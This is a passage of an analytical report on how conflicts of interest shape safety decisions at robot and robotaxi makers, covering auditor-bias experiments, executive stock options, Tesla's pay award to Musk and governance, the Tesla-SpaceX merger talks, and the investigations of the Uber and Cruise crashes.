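Many of the auditors in Gujarat and the mechanics in New York must have known they were reporting something false. But an engineer who approves a robotaxi may sincerely believe it is safe. Psychologists have turned to experiments to study whether a stake in the answer can change what someone believes, because this is hard to study in the field.

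In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave 139 professional auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. A random half imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and the rest imagined working for an outsider considering investing in the company. Those who imagined being hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

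The auditors in this experiment had nothing to gain or lose, no real client, and no need to defend their answers. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the researchers thought this had made them more suspicious than usual. A real client might well have had more influence. However, the difference between the two groups is only modestly significant (a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time), and the accounting figures that the two groups gave as correct did not differ reliably.

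A second experiment tested whether people can set such a bias aside when they have a reason to. Its 112 participants worked in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, each with an agent. The agents first gave a public opinion of the company's value, which both sides saw. They then gave a private one that only the experimenter saw, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the figure chosen by a panel of finance and accounting professors. The private estimates leaned the same way as the public ones, even though an agent who had merely been exaggerating for a client now had a reason to stop. Moore and colleagues concluded that people believed their own biased assessments.

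The stakes were tiny and the agents were not professionals, but if the finding holds for engineers, it limits what penalties can do. The threat of prosecution may deter an inspector who knows that a report is false, but it cannot deter one who thinks the report is true. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process moral seduction, meaning that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. The accounting cases left room for bias because the rules did not settle them, so better evidence might help more than stricter punishment.

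### Stock options and product recalls

Inspectors usually decide about one car or factory at a time, but chief executives influence the safety of a whole product line. Many chief executives receive part of their pay in stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price set in advance. Boards use options to make cautious executives bolder, as Gilroy (2015) explains in *Throwing caution to the wind*, a University of Notre Dame summary.

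Suppose a share costs $100 and the chief executive has an option to buy it at that price. Launching a product early is equally likely to raise the share price to $150 or cut it to $20. Shareholders would lose an average of $15 per share. The executive would gain $50 if the launch went well and nothing if it went badly, for an average gain of $25. An executive who owned shares outright, or whose older options had already become valuable, would lose money on average like other shareholders, so the temptation to launch early is strongest with new options.

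Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, tested whether companies that give their chief executives more of their pay in stock options have more product recalls. They studied companies in two industries regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, all with sales and assets of at least $10 million, and averaged each chief executive's option pay over two years, according to Public Citizen. A larger share of pay in options was associated with both a higher chance of a later recall and more recalls. Moving from 25% options to 75% raised the probability of a recall by 35%, according to figures quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016). If that is a relative increase, which seems the natural reading, a 10% chance of a recall would become 13.5%.

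The main rival explanation is that the same strategy leads to both the options and the recalls. A board that wants many new products quickly may pay in options and also hire a chief executive who enjoys taking risks, and new products have more faults than old ones however executives are paid. Recalls are also an awkward measure of safety, because a company that looks hard for defects and admits to them will recall more products than one that keeps quiet.

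The link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives. Elon Musk has led Tesla since 2008, so even if the average result applies to carmakers, it may overstate the effect of an award like his.

### Profits, debt and injuries

Pressure can also come from a company's finances. Caskey and Ozel, in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), combined American workplace injury records with stock analysts' profit forecasts. Injury rates were roughly a tenth higher at companies that only just met or beat the forecast than at those that missed it or beat it comfortably. The first group also had heavier workloads and unusually low discretionary spending, which suggests that managers compromised safety to reach the forecast. An unexpectedly busy year could raise both profits and injuries even if managers did not compromise safety. But the busiest years should often be the ones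 in which a company beats its forecast comfortably, and injury rates were lower at companies that did so.

A shortage of money seems to have a similar effect. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Cohn and Wardlaw found that injury rates rose with a company's debts and after its cash flow fell, and dropped after it received extra cash. Badly run companies might have both large debts and many accidents, so the more persuasive evidence comes from changes in cash that had little to do with how well managers ran the workplace. The study also found that companies with more injuries were worth substantially less. If so, companies that cut back on safety lost value themselves instead of gaining at the victims' expense. They may have cut back because they could not raise the money to keep their workplaces safe.

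Airlines are a closer comparison to robotaxis, because the people at risk include paying passengers. Rose, in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were followed by more accidents and incidents, especially at the smaller carriers. Because the low profits came first, the accidents probably did not cause them. But struggling airlines may have differed in other ways, such as flying more difficult routes.

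Pressure to meet forecasts mainly affects listed makers of AI-driven machines, such as Tesla. At robot start-ups, a shortage of cash is the greater danger.

### What shareholders lose in a recall

Jarrell and Peltzman, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), examined share prices after drug and car recalls in the United States and found that shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of the recall, such as repairing the cars or destroying the drugs. If that is right, a company that cares about its share price has a strong reason to find defects before it sells anything, even when its legal bills would be small.

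The result for cars did not hold up well when Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the same recalls in 1988. After correcting problems in the data, they found little sign that share prices fell significantly. Drugs may well be different, since a recall can remove a medicine from sale altogether, while a car recall usually means a free repair. A recall that Tesla can complete overnight with a software update is milder still, but a robotaxi service that has to stop running is more like a drug taken off the market.

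Even a large fall in the share price after a defect is discovered measures only the loss to people who own shares at the time, and the managers who approved the product may already have sold theirs.

### What AI companies choose to study

A company also decides which dangers to look for. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words linked to the risks of systems already in use, on topics such as medical and financial applications, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. Only 4% of the companies' papers matched.

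Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, arguing that companies have the best data on harm from their products and the least reason to publish it. The universities' figure was only 6%, which weakens this explanation. Academics don't sell chatbots, so something else must account for most of the neglect, and lack of access to the companies' data is an obvious possible cause. The companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability in general, 16% against the universities' 12%.

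Factual errors and coding mistakes, which make a product worse for the customer who pays for it, appeared in about 1.6% of the companies' papers, twice the universities' share. Misinformation, which mostly harms other people, appeared in about 0.5% of the companies' papers, a third of the universities' share. The numbers are small (24 company papers on errors and 8 on misinformation, after dividing credit among co-authors), and a keyword search will miss papers that use other words. Still, the pattern matches what the economic models predict when buyers notice some harms and not others.

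Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found something similar in 80 papers on the safe development of AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The largest group, 39%, concerned better ways to train systems on human feedback, which also makes them more useful to customers. None of the 80 covered the risks that arise when several AI systems interact. The count ends in July 2024, and both studies cover only what companies publish. A company may investigate a danger thoroughly and keep the results to itself, for commercial reasons or to avoid helping attackers. Neither study has a category for injuries caused by vehicles or robots.

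### From factories and garages to robots

None of this research examined a company that makes robots or self-driving cars, so applying it to them requires judging which circumstances are similar. The most transferable result is probably the failure of the old audit system in Gujarat. Its auditors were certified outsiders, but they still reported what the customer wanted because the customer chose and paid them. A robotaxi company that hires an outside firm to review its safety case sets up much the same relationship, so working for a different company is not enough to make a reviewer independent.

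Back-checks can only partly verify the safety of self-driving vehicles. A second team can repeat a braking test or a count of how often a car fails to notice a dummy pedestrian, just as it can remeasure a chimney's emissions ten days later and expect a similar number. But it cannot repeat the measurement of a fatal crash rate, which would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving to measure even once. Pollution auditors also had a legal limit to compare their readings with, which American reviewers of driving software lack. The decision to launch a robotaxi is therefore more like the ambiguous accounting cases, in which honest people leaned towards the client.

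The Gujarat plants had reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the study. If the regulator had never acted, more truthful audits might have changed nothing. Any reform that gives American officials better information about robotaxis might likewise change nothing if the officials never act on it.

Witnesses can see a robotaxi hit someone on a city street, but nobody can see that a chimney is 20% over its pollution limit, so a robotaxi company that knows this has less to gain from a flattering report than a polluter does. But if a humanoid robot injures a worker in a closed warehouse, or its owner at home, there may be no witness except the victim, and the maker may control the robot's recordings.

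## Who controls Tesla and SpaceX and what their leaders are paid for

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, how they pay their top managers and who holds the voting power. Tesla and SpaceX both file these disclosures, which show how Elon Musk, who runs both companies, gains or loses money and who can overrule him. The filings don't record how anyone decided that a car or a robot was safe enough to release, so they can establish that a conflict of interest exists but not whether it changed a decision.

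### What the 2025 award pays for

On 6 November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a ten-year pay award for Musk. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), which announced the result, includes the signed agreement. It offers him 423,743,904 shares in twelve equal parts. To earn each part, Musk must still be a senior executive, Tesla's market value must reach a set level, and the company must have met a set number of goals from a list of twelve. The first part requires a value of $2 trillion and any one goal, the second $2.5 trillion and any two, and the last $8.5 trillion and all twelve. Tesla's value must average the required level over both six months and thirty days, so a brief jump in the share price is not enough.

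Eight of the goals are for annual profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs. They start at $50 billion and rise to $400 billion, which Tesla must reach in three separate years. The other four goals concern products, and Tesla described its progress on most of them in *Building a World of Amazing Abundance* (2026), its website for shareholders voting at the December 2026 meeting. The figure for robots comes from the investment platform Webull.

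| Product goal | How Tesla counts it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million vehicles | All deliveries since the company's first car | More than 10 million |
| 10 million driving-software subscriptions | Daily average over three months, including one-off purchases | 1.74 million paying customers |
| 1 million robots | All deliveries since September 2025 | Hundreds built, none on sale |
| 1 million robotaxis | Daily average in commercial service over three months | Service in seven US cities |

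These counting rules affect safety. Tesla has to keep a million robotaxis in service for three months, so a suspension or a long recall would delay reaching that goal. A robot counts as soon as a customer takes control of it, and it still counts if it later injures someone and Tesla takes it back. The driving-software goal includes systems that a human must supervise.

Musk can be paid even if some of Tesla's products fail. If Tesla's value reached $5.5 trillion, he could earn eight tranches from the profit goals alone, even if the company sold no robots. He could earn four tranches from the product goals without any profit if investors valued Tesla at $3.5 trillion.

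So far Musk has earned none. Tesla was worth $1.68 trillion at the time of its December 2026 meeting (胡, 2026, *特斯拉股东大会上，马斯克只字未提与SpaceX合并事宜*), so its value would have to rise by about 19% to reach the first level. Prokerala's *Tesla shareholders to vote on Musk board seat* (2026) gives Musk's 2025 pay as $158.36 billion, but that is an accounting estimate of what the awards might be worth, and his realised pay that year was zero.

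When the shares become his, Tesla deducts $334.09 from the value of each one, the share price on the day of the grant. If Tesla is worth $2 trillion on that day and has 3.95 billion shares, as it did in October 2026, the first tranche will bring him about $6 billion. The whole award would bring him about $770 billion if Tesla were worth $8.5 trillion. If the share price ends up below $334.09, he receives nothing from the award but does not lose money on it. In this respect the award resembles the stock options that researchers have linked to more product recalls.

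Musk has much more to lose on the shares he already owns. He holds nearly a fifth of Tesla (Reuters, 2026, *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger*), a stake worth roughly $300 billion. A crash or scandal that cut the share price by 10% would cost him about $30 billion.

Musk also has to wait for the shares he earns. Tranches earned by September 2030 become his in March 2033, and later ones in September 2035. He normally cannot sell any of the shares until at least five years after earning them. This partly answers Koopman's concern about managers who collect their rewards before the crashes happen, because Musk would still hold the shares when many of the crashes came. But the ten-year limit discourages caution, because Musk forfeits any tranche he has not earned by September 2035, which makes a long product delay more expensive for him as that date approaches.

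At the same meeting, shareholders approved another 60 million shares for awards to employees other than Musk, worth about $23 billion at the October 2026 share price. All employees are eligible, so the people who review safety may well hold some.

### What the agreement says about safety

The award has no safety condition, and none of its twelve goals mentions crashes, injuries or recalls. Compensation paid to victims would reduce the profit counted towards the profit goals, but even $500 million is only 1% of the lowest of these goals.

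Tesla's summary of the award describes a clawback, a rule that lets the company take back pay, which applies if Tesla corrects its accounts and finds that Musk should not have received a tranche. It does not cover dangerous products. But the agreement also makes the shares subject to any clawback policy Tesla adopts later, as long as the policy does not single Musk out, so the board could probably add a clawback for serious safety failures if it applied the same rule to other executives.

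Musk would also lose any shares that were not yet fully his if Tesla dismissed him for cause. Cause includes wilful gross neglect or misconduct that seriously harms the company, but not conduct that he reasonably and honestly believed was in its best interests. An executive who sincerely but wrongly believed that a robot was safe would probably keep the shares. The experiments on auditors suggest that conflicts of interest tend to produce such sincere mistakes.

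One clause of the agreement lets Musk earn tranches without meeting the required number of goals if an event outside Tesla's control makes it much harder to reach the goals for driving software, robots or robotaxis. The agreement's examples include wars, natural disasters, and laws or enforcement policies that restrict these products. If such an event occurred, market value alone would decide from September 2028 whether he earned a tranche, except that the last two tranches also require a plan for his succession.

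This clause could help safety because it gives Musk less to lose when a regulator holds back a product, and so less reason to resist. But if Tesla's own engineers hold back a robotaxi because they doubt it is safe, the clause does not apply, because the delay is within the company's control. A launch stopped by the government may therefore cost Musk less than one stopped by his own staff. Directors with no personal interest in the award decide whether an event qualifies. Some shareholders opposed the award partly because they thought it left the board too much discretion.

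Shareholders have shown little interest in adding other kinds of goals. In November 2025, only 9% of votes, excluding abstentions, supported a proposal to look into linking executive pay to sustainability measures. Shareholders did not vote on linking pay to safety, so it is unclear whether that would have won more support.

### The board's case and the "robot army"

The board presented the award as a way to keep Musk and to pay him only for extraordinary results. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said that he "actually is motivated by audacious goals" in a video whose transcript Tesla filed with the SEC in October 2025. She said the award set out the growth the board expected over the next decade. Musk receives nothing unless Tesla's value rises, so the other shareholders gain whenever he does.

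This argument could also apply to safety. Tesla is unlikely to be worth $8.5 trillion if the public is afraid of its robots, so someone who wants the whole award has a reason to make them safe. That reason is weaker for the early tranches, because Tesla could reach $2 trillion on investors' expectations alone, well before anyone had enough data to know how often its robots hurt people.

Musk gave a different reason for wanting the award. On Tesla's earnings call of 22 October 2025, he asked whether shareholders could remove him after he built an enormous "robot army". He said he would not be comfortable building this army unless he had a strong influence over it, though not control. He added that his share of the votes should be small enough for shareholders to fire him if he went insane.

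The agreement fits this aim, because Musk can vote the shares in each tranche as he likes once he earns it, years before he can sell them. Until then, Tesla's corporate secretary votes them in the same proportions as other shareholders vote theirs, so they give him no extra power.

If Musk is more careful about robots than whoever might replace him, extra votes for him could make the public safer. A leader who can't easily be removed is also freer to postpone a launch and accept a fall in the share price. But the same votes would make him hard to remove if his judgement were the problem. The award also rewards him with more votes for selling more robots, whether or not they are safe.

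The award passed with 77% of the votes cast for or against it. That figure does not separate Musk's votes from those of other shareholders.

### From an investment in xAI to merger talks

At the same meeting in November 2025, shareholders voted on whether Tesla's board should authorise an investment in xAI, the AI laboratory Musk founded, which makes the chatbot Grok. About 1.06 billion shares voted in favour, 916 million voted against and 473 million abstained. Tesla's bylaws generally treat abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed with 43% support. The vote was only advisory, and Tesla said the board would consider what to do next.

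In January 2026, Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI, within three months of a shareholder vote on the idea. More shareholders had voted for the proposal than against it, but it had failed under Tesla's own counting rule. The vote was advisory, so the board had the power to invest anyway. The decision shows how little such a vote restrains the directors.

In February, SpaceX bought xAI, which had already merged with the social network X. The combined business had a net loss of $4.9 billion in 2025 and another $4.27 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX then sold shares to the public for the first time and began trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June.

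In October, Musk called a merger of Tesla and SpaceX "a good idea" and pointed to their overlap in robotics and chip design (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'*). Both companies disclosed that they had formed special committees of directors. According to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*, SpaceX said its committee would evaluate a possible combination, while Tesla said its committee would explore "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX.

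The companies had not reached an agreement when Tesla's shareholders met on 3 December 2026. Denholm told them that the committees were making progress on "a number of complex issues" but could not guarantee one. Neither Denholm nor Musk would take questions about the deal. 胡 cites media reports that the companies hoped to settle the terms before Christmas.

Tesla already builds both AI and the products that use it, and a merger with SpaceX would add xAI, a laboratory that develops general-purpose AI. While the companies are separate, Tesla could in principle test xAI's software and refuse to use it in its Optimus robots. That check may already be weak because Musk runs both companies, and a merger would remove the separate board and shareholders who could insist on it.

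### Who could say no

Musk's stake in Tesla gives him a great deal of influence but not a majority of the votes. According to a fund manager quoted by Reuters, holders of half of all outstanding shares must support a merger. If Musk voted in favour, holders of a little under two-fifths of the remaining shares would have to join him. The committees could require more, such as approval by a majority of the shares that Musk doesn't own.

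Because the test counts all shares, a small investor who forgets to vote has the same effect as one who votes no. In September 2026, the SEC cleared a voluntary Tesla programme that automatically votes participating small investors' shares as the board recommends (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*). The programme turns some of those missing votes into support for the board.

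Shareholders can also replace Tesla's directors, but slowly, because directors serve three-year terms and only some stand for election each year. In November 2025, 54% of the votes for or against backed a proposal to elect every director annually. Tesla still nominated Musk, Denholm and co-founder JB Straubel for new three-year terms in 2026, and shareholders re-elected all three.

At SpaceX, other shareholders have almost no power to overrule Musk. Public investors hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. Musk has 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, giving him 85.1% of the votes (investingLive, 2026). Class B holders also elect a majority of the board (Fortune, 2026). In its *S-1/A*, a version of the document it had to file before selling shares, SpaceX calls itself a "controlled company" and says it will use exemptions from some of Nasdaq's governance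 rules.

New Space Economy (2026) reports that no one but Musk can dismiss him. SpaceX also has a pay award that depends on milestones and continued employment. If Musk is the recipient, the employment condition gives the other shareholders no leverage over him.

CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, and two New York officials objected to these arrangements before SpaceX published them. Fortune reported that the filing included every provision they had criticised. Investors still bought the shares, accepting the arrangements in return for a share of the profits. The people who will live and work near the company's products had no part in that agreement.

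Ira Ehrenpreis could have trouble saying no to either side in a merger of Tesla and SpaceX. He sits on both boards, as IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* notes, and chairs Tesla's committees on pay and governance. Lambert's (2026) *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger* points out the overlap on the pay committee. Ehrenpreis owes loyalty to both companies' shareholders, but a better merger price for one group is a worse price for the other. When Tesla's shareholders elected him in November 2025, he received 65% of the votes for or against, compared with 87% for Joe Gebbia and 78% for Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, the other directors elected.

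Shareholders who believe that directors ignored a serious danger can normally sue them on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. Tesla allows this only for shareholders who own at least 3% of the company. A 3% stake was worth about $50 billion in December 2026, so in practice only Musk and a few very large institutions could qualify on their own. In November 2025, a proposal to repeal this requirement won 25% of the votes cast for or against it.

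SpaceX's rules are stricter. According to New Space Economy, its shareholders must take disputes to private arbitration and cannot bring class actions. They also need $1 million in shares, or 3% of the company, to put a proposal to a vote. These limits do not stop a crash victim from suing. But shareholder lawsuits can make internal documents public, including evidence of what directors knew about a hazard, and private arbitration is much less likely to.

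Musk says he has recused himself from the merger talks. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla and SpaceX are weighing a $3.5 trillion merger*, quotes him calling the process an "odd kabuki dance". SpaceX has said that a deal would still need his approval, so he could block it, and both committees know this while they negotiate.

### What the special committees are for

When someone powerful may be on both sides of a deal, companies form special committees of directors who don't have that conflict. These directors negotiate in that person's place so that other shareholders get fair financial terms. For Tesla's shareholders, the main question is how many shares in the merged company they would receive for each Tesla share. Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, argues that everyone except Musk would end up with a smaller percentage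 stake.

Denholm said that Tesla's committee was focused entirely on shareholders' interests and the company's long-term success, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Tesla Yönetim Kurulu Başkanı, SpaceX ile birleşme konusunda henüz anlaşmaya varılmadığını söyledi* (2026). A good committee might consider safety because accidents would reduce the merged company's value, but it has no duty to protect pedestrians or warehouse workers from harm that would cost shareholders little.

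The terms of the merger could still affect public safety, partly by changing what Musk's award depends on. If the merger counted as a change of control, the award's product and profit goals would no longer apply, and each tranche would depend only on Tesla's value in the deal. The merger would probably count as one if Tesla's shareholders ended up with less than half of the votes. At the market values 胡 gives ($1.68 trillion for Tesla and $1.88 trillion for SpaceX), an exchange of shares would leave them with about 47% of the merged company.

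Lambert reports that Musk's Tesla awards would pay out quickly in a merger, though the payout from the 2025 award would depend on the merger price. At $1.68 trillion, Musk would lose all twelve tranches of that award. At $2 trillion, he would earn one without Tesla having met any of the goals. Either way, he would no longer have a personal deadline for selling a million robots, unless the merged company gave him a new award with similar goals.

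The distribution of votes could matter for longer. If the merged company kept SpaceX's two classes of shares and Musk held a majority of the votes, Tesla's shareholders would lose the power to remove the person in charge of its robots. Musk said in October 2025 that shareholders should keep that power.

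## What investigations and lawsuits found at Uber, Cruise and Figure AI

Outsiders usually learn how a company decided a machine was safe only after something goes wrong, from accident investigators, prosecutors or former employees. A federal agency investigated a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car. A law firm hired by Cruise examined how the company handled a serious crash, and Cruise later made admissions to prosecutors. The account of Figure AI comes from a former employee's lawsuit, which the company disputes, so it is much weaker evidence than the evidence on Uber and Cruise.

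### Uber and the death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

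The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates accidents to find their causes and does not decide who is legally at fault. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to show how the software interpreted Herzberg as the car approached her at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
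|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

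Radar detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until the crash. But the software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it reclassified the woman, who was walking steadily across the road, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement.

The software also could not predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk until it had consistently tracked them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber had reason to expect jaywalkers. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met them, its training course included them, and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

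### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking force very suddenly. It then delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over. It did not warn the operator that this second had begun. If the danger remained, the car braked hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently.

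The emergency began 1.2 seconds before impact, so the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Immediate braking could not have stopped the car in time, but would have reduced the impact speed. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph if it had started braking at once, within the software's limits. Uber later allowed the braking force to build up four times as fast. With that change, the impact speed would have been 20 to 25 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

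Uber said it introduced the one-second delay because of false alarms, which could make a car brake violently for no reason. The NTSB accepted that the delay might be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but it objected that Uber had also removed other protections that would have made the delay less dangerous.

Uber's design switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's path across the road and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

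Uber had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's system. Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the car's brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the commands. Both systems were running together by December 2018, nine months after Herzberg's death. The two companies could have solved these problems earlier if they had considered them important enough.

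As a separate carmaker, Volvo could have refused this arrangement, but it enabled Uber to design its test cars so that Volvo's protection switched off. Dividing the work between two companies was not an effective check here.

### The operator and the company behind her

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

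The Board treated her inattention as a predictable result of the job. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as the machine improves. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. From the recordings it did check between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them.

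Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record how the software behaved. It then gave both jobs to one person, after a new tablet made recording easier. The remaining operator occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no colleague was there to notice if she was watching television.

Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people, but it had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. The head of operations was also responsible for safety, despite lacking experience in safety management. Stopping tests for safety reasons would have disrupted the programme this manager was supposed to run.

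### Did commercial pressure cause the crash?

The NTSB identified the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. It did not name commercial pressure as a cause.

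The report's clearest evidence of such pressure is Uber's explanation for removing the second operator. Uber called this an operational decision that allowed it to increase the number of test cars, so it gave up a safeguard at least partly to test faster. Its managers may not have thought the change was dangerous, though, because they may have believed that the tablet made up for the missing operator.

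Business Insider reported more direct pressure at Uber, where employees and internal documents indicated that the company turned off emergency braking partly to impress its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a demonstration ride planned for around April 2018. 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* explains that software that can't reliably tell a pedestrian from a blowing cloud of leaves can either brake for both, which makes the ride jerky, or brake less often and sometimes fail to stop for a person. The story about the demonstration is plausible, but it rests largely on unnamed employees, and the NTSB did not adopt it.

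Before the crash, Uber employee Robbie Miller also warned top management about frequent accidents, according to a leaked email described in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018). Uber's records, as the NTSB summarises them, are less alarming. They list 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. But 25 of those 33 were rear-end crashes, which are more likely when a car brakes for no visible reason, so software problems may still have contributed to some of them.

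After the crash, Uber created a safety department independent of its developers, restored the second operator and let any employee ask for testing to stop. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The result is weak evidence of how well the new software would handle an unfamiliar situation, because Uber ran the test itself and its engineers had already studied the crash. An Arizona prosecutor declined to charge Uber, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber sold its self-driving group in December 2020.

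### The Cruise collision

General Motors owned about 79% of Cruise, which developed self-driving cars in San Francisco and ran a robotaxi service with them. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who had entered a crosswalk against the signal. The impact threw her in front of an empty Cruise car, which also hit her. The Nissan's driver fled.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that the Nissan caused the second collision by throwing the woman into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi then moved forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath, according to the summary that Cruise published. This was the fault of Cruise's software, which wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and was designed to pull over after one instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error also kept the software from recognising that the robotaxi was already in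 the outermost lane.

A month later, Cruise recalled the software that detects collisions. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units and estimates that all of them had the defect. Any car in the fleet might have made the same mistake, because it came from a general rule about what to do after a crash. The rule makes sense after a minor scrape, when a car that stops in traffic may cause another accident, but it is dangerous when the software is wrong about what the car has hit.

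### What Cruise told regulators

GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out how Cruise had dealt with the authorities. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, describes what the company did that night almost hour by hour.

Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that proved the stories wrong, and its managers concentrated on correcting them. One wrote that the company was "under siege", and another wanted to release "an exonerating video". At 12:16 a.m., the communications team drafted a statement telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel found that the team did not yet know this was wrong.

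A contractor at the scene had seen blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car, and his photographs were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. A 45-second video showing the dragging had been available since 2:14 a.m., but the system did not alert anyone to it until 6:28 a.m. An engineering director worked out from other data that the car had moved, and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m.

By the time Cruise met federal, state and city officials later that day, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, including some who gave the briefings. Cruise decided to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff still didn't tell them what it showed.

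Some facts count in Cruise's favour. It sent NHTSA the full video within hours, and its employees said they discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

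Cruise was less open with the public. It never told the media about the dragging or corrected its first account, and it kept showing journalists a video that ended before the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. The department said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging, which it had learned about from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not establish for certain which video Cruise had played for the department.

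### How far to trust a report that the company paid for

*GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) points out that Cruise paid for the Quinn Emanuel report. Factories in Gujarat paid their pollution auditors in the same way. Quinn Emanuel's report still quotes embarrassing messages and blames the company's leaders. By then, Cruise also stood to gain from a harsh report, because it needed regulators to believe that it had changed.

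The report's conclusion about intent is the most open to doubt. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the officials who had attended the briefings, so its account of those meetings relies mainly on Cruise's employees and documents. The firm wrote that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, and that its findings might change. News reports made this conclusion sound firmer. Valdes-Dapena, for example, wrote in *GM’s self-driving car division is under investigation by DOJ and SEC* that the review had found no evidence of lying.

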